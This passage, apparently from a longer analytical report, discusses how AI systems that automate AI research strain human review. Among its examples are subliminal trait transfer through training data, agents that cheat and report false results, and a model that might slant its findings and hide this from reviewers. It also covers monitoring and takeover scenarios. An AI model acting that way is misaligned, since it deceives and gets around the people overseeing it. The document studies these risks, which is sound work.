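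People can also accept a proof that they don't understand. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even roughly optimal solutions to many problems. The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood it. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked Astra for some of the key claims, it had to combine statements from all over the paper.

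A proof is easier to check because the whole argument is on the page. A reader can check whether each step follows from earlier ones, and one bad step is enough to reject the argument. The spanning-tree proof covers every possible network, including those that nobody has tried. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, since Lean only checks the proof of that statement.

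Nobody can confirm by reading that a training method will work as predicted. An engineer has to test it by training a model, and a small model may respond differently from a large one. The outcome also depends on the data and on every other change in the same run, so if the successor turns out badly, there may be no single mistake to find. Even a successful run can't prove that the model is better in every way that matters, because nobody has a complete list of those ways.

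Chen and colleagues rank the signals researchers use to tell whether an AI system has improved. Formal proof checkers are the strongest, and a model's own assessment of its work is the weakest. In the papers they surveyed, AI systems improved themselves most where the signals were strong. Companies therefore need human judgement most where the signals are weak, but people also find it hardest to judge in those cases.

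### The backlog of untested ideas

Scientists outside AI companies already have more ideas than they can test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the microbiologist José Penadés, whose team took nearly ten years to explain how certain drug-resistant bacteria pass on their resistance. Google's research agent Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first among five within two days, without having seen the team's unpublished results. But an agent can only propose such an explanation, and somebody still has to test it in a laboratory, where cells take as long to grow as before.

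For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years.

Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. For someone who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three quarters.

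Hall also notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have included too many frequent users of AI. No one assessed the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, though Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that many of them seemed worth considering. If he is wrong, the backlog may be a smaller loss than it appears. AI companies can also run most of their tests on computers, which avoids laboratory delays, but they have to ration their chips.

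A backlog slows progress because a finding has no effect until somebody uses it. The invented company whose assistants had become ten times faster produced about 8.3 findings a day, but its engineers could study only five. After 120 days, 400 findings would be waiting, and a new one would wait 80 days to be studied. By then, changes to the company's models might have made some of the findings useless. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that a flood of hypotheses could even hinder science if researchers have no reliable way to check them at scale.

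The company could clear its backlog in an afternoon by approving every finding unread. Its models would benefit from the good findings at once, while the harm from a bad one might take months to appear. Because the same model would include hundreds of other changes, people might never trace the harm to the person who approved the finding. But a careful reviewer visibly delays colleagues every day. A law that requires approval would not relieve the pressure to approve findings unread unless it also ruled out "nominal or perfunctory" approval. The British draft rules out such approval for dangerous skills but not for AI research.

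Even without that pressure, scientists check some things more than others. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. They did so more often when the request needed greater expertise, which is a sensible way to use limited time. They may also have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT.

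### How closely people review AI-written code

Software offers better evidence of what happens to human review as AI output grows. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares public code from 224 organisations that work on AI in the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents wrote much code, with their public code in the three quarters up to June 2026. The unit of analysis is the pull request, a proposed change that somebody else can review before it enters the shared code.

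The typical regular contributor submitted almost three times as much code in the latest quarter as in early 2024. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for changes with traces of AI was usually about eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. For accounts that submit changes in bulk by machine, people reviewed about half of the changes in 2024 and less than 30% by 2026.

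People also wrote fewer comments per line on the code they did review. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on other changes. Reviewers had about three times as much code to read and seem to have written roughly as many comments in total as before.

A comment is an imperfect sign of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and find nothing to say. AI may also use more lines to do the same job, as Kwa found, so fewer comments per line may not mean less scrutiny of what the code does. The leading companies may review their private code differently, though there are some signs that they don't review it more closely. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who says that researchers "are losing the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research done by models, and who reports barely looking at raw code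 now.

According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic said that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. This definition doesn't require the person to understand the result.

People who rely on AI may also become worse at judging its work. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired their grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it did not save them a significant amount of time. These developers were learning something new, so an experienced engineer might lose less. But AI research keeps producing new tools, and an engineer who lets an assistant handle each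 of them will know less when she reviews its work.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is another problem. In a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of this bias. This supports the argument that a named human approver makes the process safer, if that person expects to answer for mistakes. There is less direct evidence about AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among code reviewers as future work.

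AI can also help people review, but it may not help them find the most serious problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews of the code they were examining. The developers found more minor problems but did not find more of the serious ones. They did not save time or feel more confident, and the AI's comments changed which parts of the code they looked at.

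*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. In this study, 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Several were impressed that the AI had opened the papers' code and found errors in it. One said that a human reviewer would not have done so, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong. But at least one scientist confirmed an AI's criticism by asking Claude Code, and another thought a criticism was correct without reading all the code. AI reviewers can therefore make checks on whether something works much better while leaving people with little independent knowledge of the answer.

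### Testing whether the approver understands

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" that would examine the people as well as the code. Independent experts would choose a piece of research, such as a new training recipe, and question those responsible for it at short notice. The researchers would have to explain, without help from AI, how it works, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. If nobody on the team could explain an important part, the company would have to pause every release that depended on the work until somebody could.

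The auditors would not need to examine every project. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 audits of randomly chosen projects would have a 99% chance of catching at least one. If only one in twenty would fail, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues want these checks to reveal a general loss of understanding, but random sampling is much less likely to find a single project that nobody understands.

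No company has tried the idea yet. It could turn approval into real judgement, but it could also slow research considerably, because engineers would have to keep up with what their assistants produced. To avoid failing, a company might have to apply fewer findings.

Even this strict standard does not require researchers to predict how a finding will affect the next model. They would need to understand deeply their design, code and how they reached their decisions, and to know the results well. Bodkin and colleagues say they do not expect researchers to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the field can reliably do that. The engineer who rewards short answers could pass the audit and still be surprised when her model's answers no longer express uncertainty.

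### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Inspecting a finding can reveal least about its effects when the finding is training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" language model a trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, and had it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the lists. The student often came to prefer the same animal, even though the lists never mentioned it.

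Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in detail. They told a teacher model that it loved, for example, wolves, and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removed any answer that contained anything else. They trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, then asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was. A person could have read all 10,000 answers without finding any mention of wolves.

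Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model, that is, the same starting weights. One hypothesis is that a model's words and numbers are entangled, so instructions that make the teacher more likely to produce "wolf" also make it slightly more likely to produce certain numbers. Training the student to produce those numbers then makes "wolf" more likely too, because the student has the same internal connections as the teacher. A student with different starting weights would not have those connections.

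Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They mostly used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In one version of the experiment, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% before training to 50% after it, but only when the conversation began with the same instructions as in training. With no instructions, the share was 13%. The effect also weakened when the set of added weights was too small or too large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights.

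They conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait. A developer who trains a whole successor is therefore less likely to transmit one by accident. However, they could not examine the original experiments on OpenAI's models in the same way, because OpenAI does not publish how its training service works. A successor would also fail to meet the shared-base condition if it started from new random weights, but not if it continued from its predecessor's weights.

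Subliminal learning matters more for data than for ideas because a person interprets an idea before applying it, whereas data goes into training word for word or number for number. If an assistant proposes presenting the training documents in a different order, an engineer can describe the change in a sentence and write the code herself, so nothing else in the assistant's wording reaches the successor. The idea may still have side effects, but they come from the change she chose to make. With data, the successor can learn from patterns across thousands of examples that are invisible in any one of them.

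The experiments concern traits that pass unintentionally, but a model with its own aims might also slant its findings on purpose and try to hide this from reviewers. Reading the data more closely is a weak defence in either case. A developer can do more by generating the data with a model that has a different base, and by testing how a small student model behaves after training on it.

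## Whether safety findings can be kept out of capability training

If engineers can't foresee everything a finding will do to the next model, they can't be sure that a safety finding will only make it safer. Several proposals are based on the assumption that they can. Amodei's waiting period, for example, would keep a new model out of capability research but let it do safety research from the first day. By contrast, ControlAI's British draft allows no defence for research with good aims, and MIRI's research ban would probably cover some safety work too. An exemption for safety research makes sense if its findings rarely make later models more capable, or if the findings are worth having even when they do.

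### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as safety research and helped turn language models into products. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train AI systems on goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as cleaning a table. If a programmer writes a rough formula instead, the system may score well without doing what people want. The researchers connected this problem to fears that AI systems would pursue the wrong objectives, but also wrote that solving it could extend machine learning to many more tasks.

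In their method, people watch two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score, r, that predicts these choices:

probability that people prefer A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If one behavior scores one point more than another, the reward model predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time. The system then trains on the reward model's scores, so people judge less than 1% of what it does. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

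Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team used the method on GPT-3 (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The team paid contractors to write good answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then to rank the model's own answers. It trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained GPT-3 to score higher on that reward model. Contractors preferred the resulting model's answers to GPT-3's, even when the new model, InstructGPT, had 1.3 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

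Training with human feedback made InstructGPT both safer and a better product. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, and human feedback trained it to help the user instead. The resulting model gave customers what they asked for and was more honest. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that human feedback helped OpenAI's customers more than making the model 100 times larger. For the largest model, the last stage of training took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed.

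The small model did not know as much as the large one. Contractors judged answers to the kinds of request that customers sent, and training on their feedback lowered scores on some standard tests until the team mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text. But a research assistant has to do what a researcher asks, so a method that adds no knowledge can still make a model more useful for building its successor. It can also make the model more useful to people with bad aims. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size.

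Ouyang and colleagues also give a reason to expect more cases like this. They call the performance a model loses through safety training an "alignment tax", and warn that developers may not adopt a method with a high one. Developers will be quickest to adopt safety methods that improve the product, so the safety findings most likely to reach successor models are also among the most likely to make them more capable.

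### From interpretability to new model designs

Interpretability research studies how a model produces its answers, partly so that people can rely on it in fields such as medicine and law. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes one of the field's best-known discoveries, the induction head, a small part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If a story has introduced "Doctor Okafor", an induction head helps the model follow a later "Doctor" with "Okafor". Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that these heads appear during training just as the model becomes much better at learning from earlier text in the same passage.

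The discovery was soon useful to people who design models. Transformers need a lot of compute to process long texts because they compare every word with every other, and many of the more efficient designs are worse at recalling information from earlier in the text. *Zoology* (2023), a study of recall in these designs, cites the work on induction heads as a reason to think recall matters. It describes "mechanistic design", which means using interpretability findings to create new architectures and training algorithms.

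Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, looked inside several model designs to find out why some recall better than others. One was Mamba, a state space model that takes less compute than some of the others. The researchers traced Mamba's recall to its short convolutions, which combine neighbouring words, and not to its state space component. An engineer who wants to improve Mamba's recall now knows to look at the convolutions.

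Neither study measures an improvement in a leading model, so their effect on such models is much less certain than that of RLHF. But both are capability research that draws directly on interpretability.

### Which findings spill over most

Of all safety work, evaluations probably contribute least to capability training. A test of whether a model deceives people produces a score but doesn't change the model's weights, so someone still has to invent a remedy. Tests of useful skills are an exception, because a company can train its models to do well on them. This includes benchmarks meant to warn people when AI becomes good at AI research.

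Monitoring is slightly more useful for capability work. Agents that cheat waste computing time and report false results, so a company with a monitor that reliably catches cheating can run more agents with fewer people watching. The monitor does not make the agents themselves more capable.

The spillover from interpretability is larger and harder to predict, because understanding how a model works helps people improve it as well as check it. A reviewer who read the first papers on induction heads could hardly have known that they would influence the design of more efficient models.

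Among safety findings, training methods spill over into capabilities the most, because they are meant to change the next model's weights. The risk is greatest when a method changes something general, such as how well the model follows instructions or how often its answers are right. A method that only teaches a model to refuse requests for help with weapons should add little to the model's abilities, and may make the model less useful if it starts refusing harmless requests too.

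### AI systems that do alignment research

In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents developed training methods for safety.

In the first project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a weak model supervise a strong one, as a stand-in for people who have to supervise an AI more capable than themselves. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential it recovered. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% if trained on correct answers. The best method that two human researchers tuned in a week recovered 23% of the gap, which would bring the strong model to 64.6%. Nine Claude agents recovered 97%, which would bring it to 79.4%, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

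The safety score here measures performance, so a method that succeeds makes the strong model better at the task. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, as a reward model does in RLHF. One of the agents' best methods, which recovered 93% of the gap, also used interpretability as a training signal. It searched the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that separated right answers from wrong ones, then used that pattern to decide which of the weak model's labels to trust.

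The spillover has not yet reached a production model. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, but made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic hopes that better methods of this kind could train automated researchers to do work that is hard to score, such as planning a research project. Capability research needs that skill as much as safety research does.

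In the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten faults to correct in small models, including deception, flattery and unsupported claims. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model with it for about half an hour, and used the score to plan the next attempt. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. The improvements held up on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

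The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers had tackled. This comparison favours the agents, which could try about 150 methods, while each researcher submitted an idea without seeing any results. An AI monitor approved the code for each method before it ran. A person spending ten minutes on each of the 1,601 methods would have needed about 267 hours to approve them all.

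Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a longer version of their report, gives the scores for the winning methods. Knowledge scores stayed level or improved for eight of the ten faults, and mathematics scores did so for seven. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten, and for five of them by about 10 to 12 points. The tests were small enough that a model could lose 11 points and still pass.

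These methods therefore did not raise general performance overall and may have lowered it. But a model that cheats less and makes fewer unsupported claims is a better research assistant even if its test scores stay the same.

In a trial closer to recursive improvement, Chen, Wen and Kirchner also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The winning data set had only about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual alignment training. If this works in production, the company can use the staff time and computing it saves for capability research, and nobody could detect that spillover by inspecting the data.

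In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the process over several rounds. Their system attacks a model to find weaknesses, searches for a training recipe that corrects them, and then attacks the improved model. The table shows the success rate of a type of attack that the system had not trained against, and the change in the models' general scores.

| Model | Successful attacks, before and after | Science questions | General knowledge | Following instructions |
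|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 80.5%, 17.0% | +3.0 points | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| Ministral | 100%, 27.7% | −5.1 | −3.3 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek | 98.7%, 37.7% | +1.0 | −0.9 | −2.1 |
| Safin | 64.8%, 43.4% | +1.5 | +2.3 | −1.8 |

The safety gains are much larger than any change in general ability. The three-point rise in science is a difference of six questions on a 198-question test, and each comparison comes from a single run. The process also doesn't compound, because the same older model, GPT-4o, directs the search in every round.

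The way these agents search may spread to capability research more easily than any method they find. A team of agents that improves a deception score by trying 150 methods could work on a programming score if somebody changed the benchmark. Anthropic has published its software for running such teams so that others can align their own models. The leading companies already use AI agents in capability research, so the software probably helps smaller developers more.

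### The argument for accepting some spillover

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that refusing AI's help with safety would be a serious mistake. He describes two feedback loops, one in which more capable AI speeds up capability research, and another in which AI that people can use safely helps them make the next level of capability safe, measure its risks and restrain development where necessary. If capability research gets vast amounts of AI labour while safety research still depends on people, he expects capability to advance faster than safety unless something holds capability development back for a long time.

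On this view, spillover is a drawback to weigh against the safety gained. A ban on using AI in safety research would avoid that drawback, but it would slow safety work relative to capability work wherever companies kept using AI for capability work.

If the world can only manage a limited amount of restraint, Carlsmith thinks it should use most of it in what he calls a "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to transform safety research but can't overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Each month gained then includes a great deal of AI labour. He acknowledges that the sweet spot may be short or not exist. He also sees reason to distrust a plan to race towards danger and brake at the last moment, and notes that early restraint might make later restraint easier.

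A more detailed plan, a rough draft of an alignment roadmap, accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The roadmap covers a less favourable case, in which a responsible company leads its rivals by only one to twelve months. The company would keep scaling until its AIs could automate both AI research and safety research. It would then pause general scaling and spend most of its lead having those AIs do safety work, before letting them manage further development. The roadmap's two drafters think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably still the most likely outcome under this plan.

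The roadmap accepts that some safety work can also advance capabilities. Safety research often involves questions that can't be tested quickly, and one way to train AIs for such work is to have them rediscover results in physics or mathematics. The roadmap calls this capability research and warns that it could speed up AI progress. It still leaves the training open as an option, because the AIs will eventually need the skill and training it directly might let the company stop at a lower level of general capability.

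The pause is essential because AI labour will probably help capability research more than safety research. One of the roadmap's estimates is that the speedup in safety research equals the speedup in capability research raised to the power of 0.6. If AI makes capability research 3 times faster, safety research becomes about 1.9 times faster, and if capability research becomes 15 times faster, safety research becomes about 5 times faster. Giving both the same AI help would therefore leave safety research further and further behind.

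A pause helps only if the safety work is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated alignment research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even without deliberate sabotage by an AI. Developers would then proceed with false confidence. A capability gain from the same research would be easier to confirm because it would show up on a benchmark.

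### When the pause ends

The main objection to accepting spillover is that people can't take a finding back once others know it. A company that pauses scaling for safety research can use everything it learned as soon as scaling resumes, including the findings that make training more efficient.

The size of the problem depends on how much the findings improve training. Suppose a six-month pause produces ten safety findings that each also make training 2% more efficient. Together they make it 22% more efficient. If the computing needed for a given level of ability normally falls by a factor of three each year, as MIRI's drafters assume, this gain equals about two months of progress. If all other capability research stops, the pause delays the next model by about four months instead of six. The findings would have to make training 73% more efficient to cancel the delay.

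Losing two of six months' delay matters most if delay is the pause's only purpose. If the purpose is to finish safety work that developers need before the next model, four months' delay with that work done may be better than six without it. But this depends on everyone pausing. If only one company does, its rivals can use its published findings immediately and shorten its lead while it waits.

### Holding findings back

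A company could publish less. According to the roadmap, research meant to help with safety is more likely to speed up AI progress if it is public. Companies already withhold research for this reason, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence.

Keeping a safety training method secret defeats much of its purpose, because the method protects only the models trained with it. In one of the roadmap's better endings, the leading company finds a cheap way to align very capable AI and shares the method with its competitors. Evaluations are easier to keep partly secret. A company can announce that a model failed a deception test and let outside auditors see the questions, without publishing them for others to train on.

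A company with separate safety and capability teams could keep its safety tests from its capability researchers. In the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, the operating system similarly kept one set of tests out of the agents' reach, so the agents could not tune their methods to it. The company couldn't withhold a training method, because whoever trains the successor has to use it. OpenAI had a separate alignment team in 2022, and that team's work still improved the product.

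Findings could also be screened by their measured effect on general ability. The automated studies rejected methods that lowered general ability too far, but they had no rule against methods that raised it. A rule to prevent spillover would need an upper limit on gains, which might have excluded RLHF and, with it, the reduction in made-up answers. The rule would also need much larger tests, since the tests that Chen, Wen and Kirchner used could miss a change of ten points.

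A regulator that limits the size of training runs could instead let developers use the safety finding and lower the limit to compensate. If the finding made training 22% more efficient, cutting the largest permitted run by 18% would cancel the gain. Developers could then use the safer method without getting a more capable model from it. But someone would have to measure the gain first, and the company that knows most about it would have a reason to underreport it.
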